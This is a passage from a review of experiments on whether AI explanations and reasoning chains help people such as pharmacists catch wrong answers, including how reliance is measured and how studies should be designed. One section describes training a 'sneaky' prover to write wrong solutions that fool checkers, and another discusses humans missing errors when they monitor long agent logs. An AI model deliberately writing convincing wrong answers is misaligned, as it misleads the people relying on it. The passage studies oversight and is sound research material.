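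The interactive formats helped students find errors without slowing them down, but the experiment does not establish that they saved time. No two formats differed significantly in speed, and times varied by about 40 seconds around each average. The paper also reports the same test result for accuracy, error location and time, presumably by mistake.

Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plainest steps worked well, but the more structured formats in their study changed what the model wrote, adding plans and templates for people to read. The interactive displays rearranged the same steps and put them beside the facts they depended on. Together, the two experiments suggest that structure helps when it saves readers from searching but hinders them when it adds text. Neither experiment included a group that saw no reasoning, so they cannot establish that showing it is worthwhile.

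If the model that misread the patient's weight also fills in the list of key facts, the pharmacist will see "132 kg" in matching colours in the list and in the calculation. The match would reassure the pharmacist without showing that the weight is correct. A pharmacy system would need to copy the weight and its unit into the list straight from the record.

### Making people think before they accept

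Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to keep doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice and tested three versions. Depending on the version, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

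The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Participants could find the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, much as the pharmacist can compare the chain with the record.

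| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
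| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy about the same. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its right answers cancelled most of the gain. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient for about 72 per cent of meals if they saw its advice at once, and about 67 per cent with a forcing design. If we count those choices as acceptance, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the designs probably helped people tell right advice from wrong and didn't just make them more suspicious. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design did much worse than people who had no AI.

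Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Average ratings differed little between designs, though people found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They did not find them significantly less likeable or harder to work with. The study also measured difficulty with a single question, which is a crude measure of effort.

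The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that asking for the person's own answer works better than a simple delay. A 30-second delay would add 20 minutes to a queue of forty orders, and asking the pharmacist to work out each dose first would take far longer. A hospital could instead ask the pharmacist to enter only the patient's weight before seeing the advice. That would take seconds and expose this error, but it would not help catch mistakes in other steps.

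The researchers also compared people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, high scorers made the complete replacement correctly 11 per cent of the time with a forcing design, up from 2 per cent. Low scorers went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by about 20 points on the easier choice of what to remove. A forcing design can make people pause, but they still need to be willing and able to use that time to think.

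### Showing where the model is unsure

AI models that signal doubt could help people focus their checking on the answers that need it. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The AI systems of that time are now old, but the experiment showed that a few words can change how much people rely on an answer.

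Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other interventions. Each of the 400 participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

The control group saw the ordinary advice. A second group saw the advice with a fixed disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw it with words coloured red or pink if the model had given them a low probability as it wrote. A fourth got an "implicit answer", which gave the argument but left people to draw the conclusion.

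People got 36.0 per cent of the logic questions right alone and 46.1 per cent with advice. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 62.1 per cent. None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy. Highlighting and implicit answers made people better at resisting bad advice. They also tended to make people reject more good advice, but this increase was not significant. Implicit answers took significantly longer to use.

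Only the disclaimer improved the researchers' main measure of appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. That measure is

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed.

A weakness of the ratio is that it can rise when people simply become more cautious. Someone who follows 80 per cent of good advice and 60 per cent of bad advice has a ratio of 1.3. If that person becomes more cautious about all advice, the shares might fall to 50 and 28 per cent. The ratio would then be 1.8, although d′ would still be about 0.6. Caution alone doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because people who saw it followed more of the good advice as well as less of the bad.

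Still, the result is surprising, because the warning was identical on every answer and could not indicate which ones were wrong. The result comes from two logic questions, and none of the interventions improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. Bo and colleagues expect such a warning to lose its effect as people get used to it. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also found general warnings less dependable than sources.

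Word-by-word highlighting can draw attention to the wrong words. A low probability means the model could easily have chosen another word, perhaps only because there were two equally good ways to phrase the sentence. A model that copies "132" from the patient's record would probably give that number a high probability, so the pharmacist would see no colour on the one figure that needs checking.

#### Explaining the uncertainty

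A model could also explain why it is unsure, for example because two sources disagree. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 208 people, who each saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two pieces of evidence that people could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third read a sentence restating the verdict and score. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

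| What people read | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ (own calculation) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the model's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. One example lists a quotation as raising the model's certainty and part of the same quotation as lowering it.

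People also followed the certainty score when it was useless. The researchers made high and low scores equally common on right and wrong verdicts, but people still used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high scores and 46.5 per cent of those with low ones. In ordinary use, a score may be informative, but people seem to act on it without knowing whether it is.

The last column of the table is more encouraging. People who read either kind of explanation opened all the evidence much less often, yet they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as people who had no explanation. The explanations may have reduced the work of checking without making judgements worse. However, Warren and colleagues do not compare the groups' time or workload, and reading an explanation takes effort too. The explanations of verdicts helped by quoting the evidence, so people could read the key passage without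 opening the document.

Easy access may matter more than any explanation. In this experiment, 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the experiment with web links by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most people never opened a link. The documents in this experiment were one click away on the same page, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. In early trials, people were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to its verdicts. The high use of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often busy people would check evidence if they had to find their own sources.

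### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the model itself to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their method trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
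2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training material and train it again.
4. They repeat the process for several rounds, so that the verifier becomes harder to fool and the helpful prover has to write solutions that satisfy a stricter judge.

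The researchers hope that if a weak model can check a piece of text, a person with little time can too. During training, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get answers right, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they had before that training.

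Training with the game made solutions easier to check, but it produced only about half the gain in accuracy that training for right answers alone did. The formula for joint accuracy can be used to estimate how much better people must become at rejecting and correcting wrong answers to make up for such a loss. Suppose the more trusting person from the earlier example, who accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers and can correct half of those they reject, works with a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Joint accuracy is 90.2 per cent. If a more readable model is right only 85 per cent of the time, the person would have to reject 92 per cent of its wrong answers, instead of 40 per cent, to reach the same joint accuracy. If the clearer solutions also let the person correct 90 per cent of the errors they reject, they would need to reject only 51 per cent.

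Training models to win human approval can reward convincing wrong solutions. The game avoids this because the helpful prover is not rewarded for them, but it works only if the right answers are known during training. Many school mathematics problems have known answers, but a forecast or a disputed diagnosis may not. A verifier would also need the patient's record to catch the misread weight.

Developers can avoid the loss in accuracy by leaving the model alone and producing the explanation separately, as Bhambri and colleagues recommend.

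### Reviewing an agent's plan and actions

An AI agent that books flights or changes a program leaves a record of actions as well as an answer. One way to make its work easier to check is to show the user a short plan before the agent acts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on the group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or only watch.

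The table shows how many of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it, and how often the task succeeded with no human involvement and with both kinds of involvement.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Success, no involvement | Success, editing and approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
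| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the sound ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was zero. This is slightly harsh, because the agent often completed the credit card task despite its flawed plan. But the currency plan never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. A reader could see both transactions in the plan, but would have had to know how the agent turned steps into actions to realise that it would skip one.

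Editing slightly improved the flawed currency plan but lowered the quality of all three sound plans. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan had significantly fewer successes. Approving each action helped most in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. People can check an itinerary against their own request. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54 per cent with no involvement and 56 per cent when people both edited the plan and approved each action, and involvement increased people's workload on several NASA-TLX ratings.

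One participant said they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The plans led to only two to four actions each, so length can't have been the main reason people missed the flaws.

When an agent works for hours, its record can be too long to check carefully. At five seconds a step, 3,000 steps take more than four hours to read, and few readers would stay alert for that long. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers were much less likely to reject the dangerous command after only 50 requests. Reading a random sample would not solve this. If only one step went wrong, someone who reads 100 of the 3,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it.

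An automated check could choose which steps a person reads. If it flagged 30 of the 3,000 steps and included the faulty one 80 per cent of the time, the reader would have a short list and good reason to take each step on it seriously. But the reader would be relying on the check for the other 2,970 steps.

He et al. suggest letting the agent rehearse the whole task in a simulation, so that people can see the plan and its result together before the agent acts. In the currency task, the user would see one completed transaction instead of two, without needing to understand how the agent interprets its plan. They did not test this design, and it works only when a developer can simulate the task and a user can recognise a wrong result.

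## What a convincing study would have to show

Researchers can test the case for showing reasoning by comparing people who see a model's answers with reasoning chains to people who see the same answers without them. If showing reasoning helps as claimed, the people who see the chains will spend less effort judging the answers, tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well, and make better final decisions.

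The other two results don't guarantee better decisions. If chains only save time, a pharmacist who reviews the same forty orders will make the same decisions sooner. Decisions improve if the chains also help the pharmacist replace wrong doses, or if the pharmacist spends the saved time on harder orders. A study can measure both benefits by giving each pharmacist an hour and a long queue of orders, then counting the right decisions.

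### Four possible outcomes

| | Discrimination kept or improved | Discrimination lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Checking gets cheaper and no worse | People check less and miss more errors |
| As much effort, or more | People save nothing but may catch more errors | People work as hard and judge worse |

Reasoning chains can look like a success if they save people effort but make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a pharmacist used to spend an hour checking forty orders and missed two of the four wrong doses. With reasoning chains, the pharmacist takes 20 minutes and misses three. A satisfaction survey would show that the feature is popular and saves 40 minutes, but it would not show the extra error, because the pharmacist doesn't know about it.

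An experiment on AI agents came closer to the result that developers want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found an agent's errors faster with a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display apparently saved effort with little change in accuracy. But people also became more confident, which could lead them to check less later.

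Chains can also be worth showing when they add effort. If they add a minute to each order but stop doses that would harm patients, a hospital may want them even though premise 2 is false. If they save no effort and make judgments worse, there is no reason to show them. The full traces that Fernandes and colleagues tested may be an example, but it is hard to be sure because that group also had a different model.

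### Why ratings can't settle the question

Researchers often use easier substitutes for measuring people's decisions, such as asking how much they trust or like an explanation, or setting a proxy task like predicting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both substitutes in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal, and it was right three times out of four. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

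In one experiment, people used the explanation to predict the AI's decision. In another, they made their own decision about the meal after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both kinds of explanation | 183 | 65 |
| Trusted the AI with photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with photographs | 62% | 37% |
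| Correct when the AI erred, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. Those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they did much better with the photographs. When it was right, they did about equally well with both. Accuracy in the proxy task did not show this difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

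The proxy task of predicting an AI's decision from its explanation forces people to study the explanation, but people deciding about a meal can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too tiring to examine and accepted the recommendation instead. Much of the research on reasoning chains has the same weakness. Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate chains, while Lim and colleagues told them to look for errors. Such experiments show what people can do with a chain when they have to read it, but not whether they would read it when they are busy with other work.

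Even asking people to think aloud can change the result. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do this while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers think speaking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. Eleven people are too few to establish this, but a study of ordinary use should not depend on people narrating their thoughts.

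People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed an AI's advice. Ratings can't replace counting which answers people accept, but they are still useful for finding out whether people want a feature, since people don't benefit from a reasoning chain they switch off.

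### Measuring reliance

The measure d′ separates discrimination from a general tendency to accept answers, but it counts agreement as acceptance. A pharmacist who would have chosen the same dose anyway didn't need to rely on the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for their own answer first, then showing the advice and letting them change their mind. They use two measures:

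relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Suppose a pharmacist chooses a dose for each of 100 orders before seeing the model's. In 70 orders, the two doses match and are right. In another 20, only the model's dose is right, and the pharmacist switches to it in 12, so relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. In the last 10, only the pharmacist's dose is right, and the pharmacist keeps it in 7, so relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. A study needs both figures, because someone who always switched would score 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

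Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI's advice was wrong half the time. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9 to 69.5 per cent). The researchers conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often.

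Without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 28.1 per cent when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers in both cases, which is weak evidence for Schemmer and colleagues' view that they recognised wrong advice. With explanations, they switched 38.9 and 30.6 per cent of the time. The gap between right and wrong advice widened by about 7 percentage points, but the standard error of that increase is roughly 6 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

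Asking for a first answer may also make participants check advice more carefully than ordinary users would, since it was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the experiment on carbohydrates. Researchers could avoid this by having a separate group answer the same questions alone. They would then know how hard each question was, but not whether a particular person had changed their mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds only limited research on whether they are valid across different fields.

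#### Two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the harm of following a model too often or too rarely from the harm of following it in the wrong cases. The paper defines a person's reliance level as the chance that they choose the model's answer when it differs from their own. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and makes the best possible choice between them.

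In the example, the pharmacist follows the model in 15 of the 30 disagreements (12 where it is right and 3 where it is wrong). If an ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, the results would be:

| How the dose is chosen | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the pharmacist's first answer | 80 |
| Always the model's answer | 90 |
| Ideal choice in every disagreement | 100 |
| Ideal choice, but following the model in only 15 disagreements | 95 |
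| The pharmacist's actual choices | 89 |

The pharmacist makes 11 fewer right decisions than the ideal. Five of these are reliance loss (100 − 95), because the pharmacist follows the model in only half of their disagreements, although the model is right in two-thirds of them. The other six are discrimination loss (95 − 89), because the pharmacist often follows the model in the wrong cases. To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the ideal score and the score of the pharmacist or the model alone, whichever is higher. Here that difference is 10 (100 − 90).

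Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-test questions from Bansal's 2021 experiment. They found that people followed the AI too often, but that this accounted for very little of the loss, most of which was discrimination loss. Helping people tell cases apart could therefore have helped much more than warning them to trust the AI less. The main calculation may overstate discrimination loss by assuming that an ideal reader could learn more from each question than is possible, but a more conservative calculation led to the same conclusion.

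The framework assigns no discrimination loss to a pharmacist who follows the model in every disagreement, because there is only one way to follow it every time. It counts all of the loss as reliance loss, even if the pharmacist can't tell a good dose from a bad one. Researchers should therefore also report d′ or the two acceptance rates. The framework's ideal decision-maker also has to choose between the pharmacist's original answer and the model's, whereas a real pharmacist may use a reasoning chain to find a different dose.

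This calculation can also keep researchers from running a study that has little chance of success. In an older experiment on hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than people that even ideal choices between their answers would barely have beaten the AI alone, so almost nothing shown on the screen could have produced complementary performance. A short pilot test would show whether people and the model make different mistakes.

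### What each group should see

Everyone in the study should judge the same answers from the same model. The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues used different models, and in the radiology experiment GPT-4 got one more case right when it explained its steps. Researchers can avoid both problems by storing the answers in advance, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did with GPT-5.1's advice on whether used cars were overpriced. A study of reasoning chains should include the model's own wrong answers in the stored set, with the chains that led to them, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own.

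A study could then assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What people see | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The question alone | Measures what people can do unaided |
| Answer only | The model's answer | Provides the comparison for every chain |
| Empty text | The answer and a passage that gives no reasons | Measures the effect of having any text at all |
| Plain chain | The answer and numbered steps | Measures the effect of the reasoning |
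| Human-like chain | The answer and the same steps, written as a person thinking aloud | Measures the effect of the wording |

The passages in the last three groups should be about equally long, because longer explanations make people more confident whether or not the answer is right. For the levofloxacin order, the empty text might begin "I considered the patient's details, looked at the factors that matter for this medicine and worked through them to reach a suitable dose". It would continue like this until it was as long as the chains.

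The idea of an empty explanation comes from a 1970s experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for a similar effect with a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten who got an explanation with details of the app's calculations chose it, as did four of the ten who got an empty explanation. Trust was similar with both kinds of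 explanation and higher than with none.

With groups of only ten, the difference between none and four could be chance. The empty explanation also promised that the recommendation would give "the best result", which is a weak reason to accept it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it worked. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of meaningless text each time, rather than assume it raises acceptance. Eiband and colleagues recommend an empty explanation as a baseline for this reason. If a real chain does no better than the empty text, its content isn't helping.

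The two chain groups should differ only in wording, and each should see both sound and flawed reasoning. If phrases like "wait, let me double-check that" make people accept more answers whether the steps are sound or flawed, the wording persuades them without helping them check. If people reject flawed reasoning more often when the wording is plain, the human-like wording makes errors harder to notice. The appearance of an explanation can mislead people about a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

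All the groups should hear the same description of the AI. FCAI, a Finnish research centre, warns in *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that expectations can influence results unless a study includes a placebo control. If only the groups shown reasoning chains heard that the AI was an "advanced reasoning model", they might do better because they expected to.

How a study pays its participants also matters. Palod and colleagues paid people for each correct judgment, so wrongly accepting an answer cost them as much as wrongly rejecting one. If the answers were drug doses, wrongly accepting one should cost more. Fernandes and colleagues offered people a bonus for correctly estimating their own score, but no direct reward for solving the problems.

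Researchers should record both time and workload, since a reasoning chain can feel easy and still take longer to use. They should not set a minimum time for each answer. Mishra and colleagues kept people on each car for at least 20 seconds, which discourages careless clicking but hides any time a quick reader could have saved.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose people accept half of the wrong answers without a chain, and researchers want to detect a fall to 40 per cent. The standard formula is

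judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 judgments of wrong answers in each group.

That figure assumes the judgments are independent. But someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another, so four judgments from one person contain less information than four from different people. If the correlation between a person's judgments is 0.1 and each person sees four wrong answers, the study needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many judgments, or about 499 per group from 125 people.

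Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group, and each person saw four wrong answers. On the same assumptions, they could reliably detect only a fall of more than 20 points. The largest difference between any of their groups and the answer-only group was about 7 points.

Showing that chains do no harm takes even more people. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a real increase in how often people accept wrong answers. Researchers have to decide in advance how large an increase they would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If people accept half of the wrong answers with or without a chain, and each person again sees four, ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points takes about 2,040 judgments, or 510 people, per group. Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect differences in overall accuracy of 3.7 points or more. They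 treat anything smaller as beyond what their experiment could measure, not as evidence of no effect.

Studies also need many different wrong answers. In the used-car experiment, some cars were much harder to judge than others, while people hardly differed in accuracy. If all 125 people had judged the same four wrong answers, the study would have shown how chains affect those four, but perhaps not others. Mishra and colleagues drew each person's 16 cars from a pool of 64, a quarter of which came with wrong advice.

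Crowd workers make large groups affordable, but most of them can't check a drug dose, so a hospital could learn little about its pharmacists from a study of crowd workers alone. Experts are harder to recruit, and having each of them judge more answers only partly makes up for having fewer experts. If each expert judged 20 wrong answers, a group would need about 56 experts. Even with hundreds of wrong answers each, it would need at least 39, because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another. The step-by-step group in the radiology experiment had 23 radiologists and only four wrong diagnoses.

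### How often the model should be wrong

Most experiments make the model wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In Palod's study, where half of the answers were wrong, people with raw traces accepted 75 per cent of right answers and 54 per cent of wrong ones, so 42 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. If only one answer in twenty had been wrong and they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the share would have been

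0.05 × 0.54 ÷ (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.75) = 3.7 per cent.

Even when people are equally good at judging answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A high share in an experiment doesn't mean that it would be as high with a better model.

The AI's error rate can determine whether a display seems to help. Mishra and colleagues showed some people an AI's overall advice about a car along with two separate judgments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. These people accepted 74.7 per cent of right advice and 64.2 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 69.8 and 58.1 per cent among people who saw only the overall advice. Because the AI was right three times out of four, people who saw the separate judgments were about 2 points more accurate, although this difference was not significant. If half the advice had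 been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have made them slightly less accurate than the others. The display made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was about 0.3 with or without it).

Acceptance rates may change when errors become rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items in visual searches, and in 2013 that newly trained airport screeners do too. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions between people and AI, cites both results. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label data for AI also missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer.

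In one of that paper's experiments, people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10 per cent of the cases. Combining several people's judgments reduced errors in almost every other condition, but not the misses in this one. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make, so a second pharmacist might not catch a rare error either.

Accepting more answers can be sensible when errors are rare, because most of the answers that look doubtful will be right. But people may also accept more because they have largely stopped checking, and a low error rate among the accepted answers can hide this. Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong, and people accept 95 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. Only about 4 per cent of the answers they accept are wrong, even though they miss most of the errors. A study should therefore report the share of wrong answers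 that people accept, and include at least one condition in which errors are as rare as they would be in practice.

If one answer in twenty is wrong, a person has to judge 80 answers to see four wrong ones. A group of 125 would make 10,000 judgments, which is too many for a single session but reasonable over four weeks, with each person judging twenty orders a week. A longer study would also give the novelty of a thinking chatbot time to wear off. If participants learned the right answers afterwards, they could discover where the model tends to fail. Researchers could then compare the first week with the last to see whether pharmacists had learned to look for weights in the wrong units or had stopped reading the chains.
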